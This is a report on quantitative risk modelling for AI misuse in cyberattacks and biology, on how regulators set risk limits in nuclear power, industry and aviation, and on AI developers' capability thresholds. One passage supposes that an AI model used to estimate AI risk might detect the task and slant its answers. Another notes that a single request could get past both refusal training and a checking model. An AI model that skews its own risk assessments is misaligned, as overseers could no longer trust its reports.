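A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It linked the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). It compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. One was the best scores of autumn 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and the other was a hypothetical AI model that solves everything in both.

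AI at the 2025 level raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses rose further with the hypothetical AI model. AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The increase sometimes came from a larger number of attackers, and sometimes from attacks that succeeded more often or did more damage.

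In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated losses fell. One reason given was that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall was an artefact of the method. The baseline curves had long upper tails, and the estimators often replaced these curves with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off the tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

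Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less confident and given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine.

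The experts also had incomplete information. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios depend on. The risk models assume that attackers can get past an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. Murray and colleagues recommend using the figures to set priorities but advise against basing decisions on the exact values, which fits the distinction between ranking risks and checking them against a limit.

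### AI models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by answering in the role of five invented cybersecurity specialists. The case for simulating experts is mostly practical, since a single risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, few people know both AI and computer crime well, and the nine scenarios required thousands of estimates. The simulated experts' probability estimates also came close to those of the human experts in the scenario that both groups assessed, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%.

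The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. When the estimates were multiplied together, these differences compounded, so the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high using the human experts' estimates. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But for a developer checking a release against a limit, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and eight of the nine scenarios rely on the simulated experts.

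The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence because all five were the same AI model with different instructions. For some factors, they gave a smaller increase for an AI model that could solve harder tasks. This is inconsistent with the rules they had been given, though the ranking of tasks by difficulty may have been wrong. In an earlier test, their answers followed the same trends as only one of two groups of human experts.

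Jackson and colleagues, in their report on a workshop about AI risk modelling, raise the further problem of circularity. An AI model that estimates the danger of AI models is the same kind of system as the ones it assesses, and a more capable one might detect that it is being used to assess risk and slant its answers. The workshop participants also expected policymakers to trust human experts more, even when the AI's forecasts are equally good. They were still keen to test the approach because the alternative is often no estimate at all.

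### How small uncertainties become large ones

Even careful estimates of each factor can leave the total too uncertain to use. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 3 attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage:

100 × 3 × 0.08 × $1 million = $24 million a year

The acceptance criterion is $50 million, so the risk seems to be less than half of what is tolerable.

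Now suppose that each factor could be up to three times too high or too low. There could be 33 to 300 groups, each making 1 to 9 attempts, with a success rate between 2.7% and 24% and damage between $0.33 million and $3 million. Suppose also that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Estimates this precise would be good by the standards of AI risk modelling.

If the errors are independent, an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. Because the factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale, and four independent errors of equal size add up to √4, or 2, times one of them:

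2 × ln 3 = ln 9

The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of 9 either way, or from $2.7 million to $216 million. If the errors are fully correlated, none of them cancel, so the total is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 either way, or from $0.3 million to $1.9 billion.

The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. An analyst who underestimates how useful an AI model is to criminals will tend to set all four factors too low. The factors can also affect each other, since a crime that succeeds more often attracts more criminals. Murray and colleagues captured some of this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and by keeping each expert's answers together, but they did not model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers.

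The $50 million limit lies well inside both ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance that true losses exceed the limit is about 29% with independent errors and 39% with fully correlated ones. A developer that approved the release because the $24 million estimate is below the limit would be ignoring a roughly one-in-three chance that true losses exceed it.

The result also depends on whether the developer compares the median or the mean with the limit. The $24 million is the median, with half the probability on each side. The mean is about $59 million even with independent errors, because a few very high values pull it up. The same risk estimate would pass if the developer used the median and fail if it used the mean. Skew like this also occurs in practice. When Murray and colleagues combined their human experts' answers, the distribution was so skewed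 that its mean was above the 75th percentile.

To be 95% confident of staying below $50 million, the developer would need a central estimate under $5.6 million if the errors are independent, or under about $0.6 million if they are fully correlated. It could instead keep the $24 million estimate and narrow down each factor to within about 1.4 times either way, or 1.2 times if the errors are correlated. Nobody can currently count criminal groups that precisely. Rare, enormous attacks are a further problem. Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates them, because it asks experts about average damage and people find it hard to include extreme cases in an average.

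### Estimating the chance of crossing a threshold

When the dollar figure is so uncertain, analysts could instead try to estimate the probability that a threshold has been crossed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has a table that lists the probability of each of its possible states, given every combination of states of the variables that influence it.

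In a hypothetical network, whether phishing crosses a threshold depends only on whether AI writes convincing messages and whether email filters keep up with them.

| AI writes convincing messages | Filters keep up | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 15% |

Suppose analysts put the chance of convincing messages at 70% and the chance that filters keep up at 60%, and treat the two as independent. Weighting the four rows by their likelihood gives a 23% chance of crossing the threshold. If tests then confirm that the messages are convincing, this rises to 30%. If analysts instead learn that the threshold has been crossed, the chance that the filters had fallen behind rises from 40% to 80%. Setting the filters to "keep up" shows that better filters would cut the original risk from 23% to about 8%.

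Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to a sample threshold, which is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep pace, or when it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats defenders face. For phishing, they look for evidence on the realism of messages, the targeting of victims, automation and the volume of attacks. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated, personalised phishing emails. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. They also cite an industry count in which phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is much better evidence about AI, because many other things could have increased the count. The phishing case shows that a threshold can be broken down in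 this way, but it is not a finished estimate.

Both groups use Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues model particular attacks in detail and estimate the losses in dollars, while Jackson and colleagues include defenders and the wider conditions around an attack, and estimate the probability of reaching a state such as "intolerable". Dollar losses can be compared with a financial limit and, eventually, with crime figures. The probability of reaching such a state suits a regulator who has to decide when to order an audit or a pause.

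The two methods also fail in different ways. If Murray and colleagues leave out a common type of attack, their total is too low. The threshold method can fail because its wording is vague. Two analysts who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about what counts as a "dramatic" shift, and a probability of 23% is then a precise figure for an event that nobody has defined. Jackson and colleagues admit that their sample threshold has some of the vagueness they criticise in company policies, and hope that measurable variables will remove it.

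The probability tables can also become very large. If a variable has four possible states and depends on five others with four states each, its table has 1,024 rows and needs 3,072 separate probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The threshold method makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from, but the numbers in its tables depend on the same scarce data and the same small pool of experts.

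### Trials that test a single link

Controlled uplift trials, in which some people use an AI model and others have only the internet, can replace some of this guesswork. The most prominent trials have been in biology, because a central worry is that AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also worked on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

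Developers run similar trials before release. In May 2025, Anthropic reported one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans scored an average of 25% in the group with only internet access, 42% in the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% in the group with Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times the score without AI. The groups were very small, and the graders judged written plans, which are useful to an attacker only if he can carry them out.

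*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial conducted in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent a virology workflow. The researchers registered the trial in advance. Two of its funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

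Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap at 69% against 55%. None of these differences, including the one on the core workflow, was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

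The contrast with the 4.16-fold gain at the computer suggests that test scores overstate how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and beginners may not notice the mistake they need to ask about. But the trial doesn't show that AI gives no help, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The plausible range for AI's effect on a typical task also includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit, so an analyst who used this result in a risk model would still have a wide range for that factor.

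All three biology trials also tested AI models that developers have since replaced. Zhang's result suggests that the gap between computer and laboratory could narrow as AI models improve and people learn to use them better. The cyberattack studies also predate the latest AI models. The automated phishing experiment is from 2024, and the experts in the ransomware study gave their estimates before AI models began to complete 32-step simulated attacks in April 2026. A new trial takes months to organise, so its results usually arrive after a more capable AI model has come out. An old trial that found large uplift is still a warning, but one that found little uplift is weak evidence that the current AI model is safe.

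### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Trials can't measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, or how far one would spread, so analysts rely on expert judgement. In a survey published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

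The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is a judgement that nobody can check against outcomes. It corresponds to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, enough to matter for almost any acceptance criterion.

The experts' forecast of AI progress was easier to check. Most of them thought that AI would not reach the specified level on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, indicated that a model OpenAI released in April 2025 had already reached it. The experts could still be right about the consequences of AI progress, but their lower figure was already out of date because it applied only while AI remained below that level.

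The laboratory trial, by contrast, suggests that the experts' estimates may have been too high. They had to estimate the risk of catastrophe from a test score, and they did so before anyone knew how little AI of that generation would help novices complete the work. Some might now estimate a smaller increase in risk for the same score. Others might reply that the most dangerous users are trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

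Experts and analysts could learn more from such trials by predicting the results beforehand. Murray and colleagues want to register their risk models' predictions before researchers run new cyber trials, then compare them with the results. One of their scenarios could also be tested outside the laboratory. In it, once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group carries out many more ransomware attacks that both steal and lock victims' data. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large, but they would find it harder to establish that AI caused it, because criminals' methods and the AI models available to them change at the same time.

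## How regulators choose an acceptable level of risk when the estimates are weak

Long before anyone could estimate the risks well, regulators had to decide whether reactors could run and airliners could fly. They needed a limit on risk and ways to avoid relying too much on the estimates they compared with it.

Better evidence can improve a risk estimate, but it can't settle how much harm to accept, and some regulators give the two questions to different groups. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes one such arrangement for limiting workers' exposure to toxic chemicals. A technical committee reviewed the science and looked for an airborne concentration that posed minimal risk. If it couldn't identify one, as with many chemicals that cause cancer or asthma, a second committee weighed health against the cost and effort of reducing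 exposure. The data seldom allowed anyone to convert a concentration into a probability of disease, so the concentration was a stand-in for risk, much like a capability threshold in AI.

### Comparing a new risk with old ones

Regulators can base a limit on the risks people already live with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this after the Three Mile Island accident. Its governing law required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it, and regulators had never stated how much risk remained at the reactors they licensed.

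According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an advisory committee proposed the first trial safety goals for nuclear power in 1980, using coal as one benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large plant. The committee therefore proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

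The final policy of 1986 compares nuclear risk with everyday risk instead. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first goal comes to 1 in 2 million a year. The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant.

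A risk of 1 in 2 million is hard to estimate, so the NRC also uses a figure for an earlier stage of an accident. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century. For new designs, they accepted a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged.

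A stand-in like this can turn out much stricter or looser than the goal it represents. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define a large release. After several years of looking for a definition, NRC staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC gave up the search in 1993.

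A more basic weakness of comparison is that people may put up with an existing risk only because they have no choice. And if society allows every new technology to add 0.1%, the total risk keeps growing.

### Cost-benefit analysis and the tolerable band

Regulators can instead ask whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. If cost and benefit are compared directly, a £3 million measure that prevents two deaths isn't worth its cost, because the benefit is valued at about £2 million.

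Used alone, this method sets no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear if other people gain enough from it. HSE warns that a fixed limit, however, can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases and require protection at disproportionate cost. HSE therefore combines the two in a framework it first developed for nuclear power stations. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances, and risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable. Risks between the two limits are tolerable only if the company reduces them as far as reasonably practicable.

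| Type of risk | HSE's figure, per year | How HSE uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of either | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

The lowest figure comes from comparison with everyday risk. A person's risk of death from all causes averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million is very small. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because other people impose the risk on them. HSE admits that both upper limits rarely matter in practice, because they come from international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding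 sea fishing), the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 13,000.

HSE derived its figure for large accidents from a level of risk that ministers had accepted. Parliament had discussed reports on the risk from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

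The duty to reduce risk within the band goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. A company may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The £3 million measure that saves two lives could therefore still be compulsory, since its cost is only one and a half times its benefit. HSE sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, and it doesn't accept a company's inability to pay as an excuse.

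The British duty could require an AI developer to add safeguards even when its estimated risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose the developer estimates $7 million a year in residual harm, under its limit of $10 million, and another safeguard would cost $4 million a year and prevent $3 million of that harm. The fixed limit alone would let the developer stop at $7 million, but the duty would probably require it to add the safeguard. This is useful when the $7 million estimate is unreliable, because the developer can't justify stopping just by showing that the estimate is under the limit. But the developer still has to estimate how much harm the safeguard would prevent, and that figure is uncertain too.

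In a later edition of its nuclear guidance, HSE noted that regulators were applying the same method to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats tolerability as central to its decisions.

### Outright prohibition

Regulators sometimes ban an activity because they don't trust any way of controlling it. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes easily from a solid into the air. HSE gives a similar reason for refusing to license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In that design, when cooling water turns to steam, the nuclear reaction can speed up and boil off more water. A regulator can object to the design without calculating how often this would happen.

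Banning an activity doesn't require a precise risk estimate, but it gives up all the activity's benefits. HSE notes that British safety law contains few complete bans. The bans HSE describes were easier to justify because industry had alternatives, such as pottery glazes that release much less lead.

Public opinion can also lead to strict control of a small risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that offer certain adventure activities. The historic death rate was low, and regulators normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. HSE explains the decision by the high standard of care that society expects from organisations that look after young people, which an estimate of the number of deaths doesn't capture.

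### Aviation's one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration ties the permitted frequency of a failure on an airliner to its severity. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, a failure that could injure passengers is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that could kill a small number of them is allowed about once in 10 million hours. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, is allowed about once in a billion hours.

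The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough arithmetic. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of such accidents due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system faults together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target by 100. If an aircraft has 300, each can meet its limit while the total risk is three times what regulators intended.

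The FAA may also accept a calculated risk of up to three in a billion as still being "on the order of" one in a billion. It tells manufacturers that meeting the number provides some evidence of safety, though not necessarily enough.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the estimate

The FAA combines its numerical limit with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If a manufacturer calculates that one part would fail and bring down the aircraft only once in 10 billion hours, the FAA would normally still reject the design, even though that rate is a tenth of the limit. It makes exceptions only for failures that would need extremely rare conditions to become catastrophic, or that are so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to occur.

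Designers usually satisfy the rule with backups, but a backup can fail without anyone noticing. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA says accidents and incidents happened partly because its standards didn't control these hidden faults well enough. It therefore added limits for cases where a hidden fault and one more failure would together be catastrophic.

In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second failure has a 1 in 4 million chance of happening on a given flight. The chance of both is one in a billion per flight. The flight lasts two and a half hours, so the chance per hour is well within the main limit. The combination still fails because the hidden fault may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present. When the fault is present, one more failure is enough to cause a crash, however small the combined probability.

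The FAA also does not apply the probability calculation to some equipment, such as evacuation slides and emergency lighting. It requires specific design features or reliability tests instead, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it could not define suitable scenarios to analyse.

Nuclear regulators rely on successive layers of protection, an approach they call defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes three nested barriers around radioactive fuel: sealed metal cladding, a sealed steel cooling system, and a containment building. Remote siting and emergency plans add protection if all three fail. The NRC has called risk assessments too imprecise to do more than supplement its other methods. In 1990 its commissioners decided not to make its safety goals licensing requirements. Plants have to comply with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the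 goals to judge whether those regulations are good enough for plants in general.

Regulators also make conservative assumptions when estimates are weak. Before they could calculate the probability of an accident, nuclear regulators assumed that a severe one would happen and made designers limit the consequences. HSE treats a chemical that may cause cancer as though it does. It also divides the highest dose that had no harmful effect in studies by a safety factor, which depends on the quality of the data and on whether they come from animals. Toxicologists commonly divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If 100 milligrams did no harm to rats, the limit for people would be 1 milligram. These factors are round numbers, but they allow for error in a direction that toxicologists have good reason to expect.

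For most workplaces, HSE starts with established good practice and requires it regardless of the estimated risk. A dangerous machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a minute a day. This saves a lot of calculation, but it only works in an industry with enough experience to know what good practice is.

All these methods have drawbacks. Stacking conservative assumptions can make a safe plant look dangerous, and nobody can say exactly how much safety a factor of 10 adds. Layers also give much less protection if one event can defeat several of them. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA advised designers to combine two or more protective principles, because one is seldom enough.

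### Fukushima and events beyond the design basis

Engineers design a reactor to withstand a defined set of accidents and natural hazards, known as its design basis. They used to give much less attention to anything worse because they considered it too unlikely. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded it. The operator had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres, although its own trial calculations in 2008 had shown that one of more than 15 metres was possible. The water disabled most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The plant had layers of protection, but the same wave disabled several of them.

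A year after the accident, the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for the loss of normal power and cooling, whatever the cause. Operators bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a disaster was unlikely to destroy them, and arranged for more to be brought in from off-site. They didn't have to estimate how likely such a loss was. The NRC treated the measures as necessary for adequate protection, so operators couldn't avoid them on grounds of cost.

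The NRC had accepted that it should prepare for events outside the design basis, but its commissioners still disagreed about how much to spend on them. In 2013 they decided not to order filters for the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima, and ordered stronger vents instead. Their staff had recommended the filters, although the calculated benefits alone didn't justify the cost. In 2019 the commissioners made the preparations for lost power and cooling permanent, but voted three to two to remove a requirement that these plans cover newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards.

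### How much evidence is enough

Regulators also have to decide how sure to be before they act on an estimate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

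For an AI release, let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *R* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *W* the cost of withholding a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when:

p × R < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < W / (W + R)

If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should release the model when the chance that it is dangerous is below 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, that chance has to be below 1%. A developer that is 90% sure its model is safe has enough evidence to release it in the first case but far too little in the second.

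Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and leave the decision to others, which would keep the estimate free of value judgements. Rudner had anticipated this reply. By his argument, a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted that 1% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient.

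Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make much earlier. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to allow a harmful one. In her view, values can help to settle how much evidence is enough, but they are never evidence, so scientists may not simply choose the result they prefer.

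Gregor Betz has defended the older view, that scientists can keep value judgements out of their estimates, by pointing out that they can report a range and its assumptions instead of a single number. This works well for the final figure but less well for the hundreds of small decisions behind it, such as how to grade a borderline answer in a test of biological knowledge. Regulators can still separate the estimate from the limit, as long as they don't assume that the estimate is free of value judgements.

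The same argument applies to trials of AI uplift. In the eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI did not do significantly better than novices without it. A conventional significance test mainly guards against reporting an effect that isn't there, but for a release decision, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. A more suitable test would check whether the data rule out an unacceptable amount of uplift. The trial's plausible range for a typical task went up to a 2.62-fold improvement, so a developer that could tolerate only a 1.5-fold improvement could not have used the result to show that its model was safe enough.

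### Expected value and precaution

In expected-value reasoning, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The total includes the benefits of a release and the harm from delaying it, which a risk limit alone leaves out. The method also requires people to state how likely they think a disaster is.

The best objection to using expected value is that the decision can depend almost entirely on a guess. Suppose a release would bring $200 million in benefits but might contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million if the probability is 1 in 10,000 but $1 billion if it is 1 in 100, so the choice of estimate determines whether the benefits exceed the harm. Reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. A defender of expected value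 would reply that a decision based on any other rule still implies a probability. A regulator who blocks this release to prevent the catastrophe acts as though its probability is above 0.2%, even without stating an estimate.

Precautionary reasoning gives more weight to severe harm when its probability is unknown. The best-known version, from a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that when serious or irreversible environmental damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. HSE applies the precautionary principle where evidence or a plausible explanation gives good reason to expect serious harm and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. It then works from a credible bad scenario. Stronger versions of the principle would ban an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

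The main objection to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that they can forbid every option, including doing nothing. An AI model that helps criminals break into networks may also help defenders find the same weaknesses first, so either releasing or withholding it could cause a disaster. A regulator applying the principle has to decide which danger to guard against, and that seems to require the probability estimates the principle was meant to do without.

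The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend a narrower form of precaution: preparing for the worst case only when probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcome is intolerable, and people would lose relatively little by avoiding it. These conditions make precaution easier to justify for a specific use of a model than for the whole model. A request for detailed help with a biological weapon fits them fairly well, because few people have a legitimate need for it, but a general ability to write code fits them much less well, because withholding it would deprive millions of people of something useful.

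### What carries over to AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that AI companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. This resembles how the NRC uses its safety goals. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as an unusual case in which a risk threshold helps determine safety measures instead of deciding each case directly. They would also let risk estimates directly inform release decisions, but only as one consideration among several, and would give them more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

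Regulators have several reasons to want a risk threshold. A company that fixes a limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. A limit on harm also leaves a company free to replace its safeguards with better ones. However, a strict rule would reward companies for producing low risk estimates. One limit is also hard to set for a general-purpose model, which a company may sell to hospitals, schools and programmers.

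The compromise is sensible, but a company that treats the risk estimate as one consideration can still release a model that passes its capability tests when the estimate is far above the limit. A nuclear operator can't take advantage of vague safety goals in this way because it also has to satisfy the NRC's regulations. AI companies could partly fix this by copying the FAA. An estimate above the limit would stop a release, but an estimate below it would never be enough to allow one. This would weaken the incentive to produce a low estimate but not remove it, since a high estimate would still block the release.

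Touzet, Papadatos and their co-authors compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks, and they want the same approach for AI. One such guarantee is the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. An AI equivalent might be that no single prompt can get a model to give complete instructions for a biological weapon.

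Nobody can currently give that guarantee. Engineers can trace what happens when a reactor valve sticks because they know what each part is for, but AI developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to fit data, and they have no blueprint that shows how it will respond to every request. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until that research succeeds, firm rules are more practical for how people access the model than for how it behaves. A company can require two people to approve access to a dangerous capability, or keep the model off the public internet. Those rules stop working once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run a copy.

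Nuclear regulators also have failure records for pumps and valves, physical barriers that they can inspect, and a known population within ten miles of each plant. A widely available AI model has no comparable boundary. Its safeguards may also be less independent than they look, since one cleverly worded request could get past both the model's training to refuse and a second AI system that checks its answers. Most of the harms in the cyber and biological risk models are deliberate, so an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest safeguard is the normal case for AI misuse. Sabotage is only one complication among many for reactors, but in 1980 the NRC's advisers listed it among the reasons why nobody could confidently demonstrate a core-melt frequency much below 1 in 10,000 a year.

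AI also lacks an agreed limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set one, because doing so involves weighing harms to the public against benefits, deciding how much safety should cost, and choosing how to treat uncertainty. For now, companies mostly make these choices themselves, and even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves them to define their own acceptance criteria.

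## How AI developers define and justify capability thresholds

By late 2025, METR had counted twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These four companies worry about similar catastrophes, but they set different capability thresholds and explain only part of their reasoning.

### The limits in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm reaches the "High" level and needs safeguards before release. A model that opens a new route with no ready precedent reaches "Critical" and also needs safeguards during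 development. OpenAI committed to halt development of Critical models until it had specified those safeguards.

According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI kept using the old levels. Its *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported another in November.

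Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities the model would need to cause that harm. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It also uses alert thresholds as a safety margin, to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

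The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

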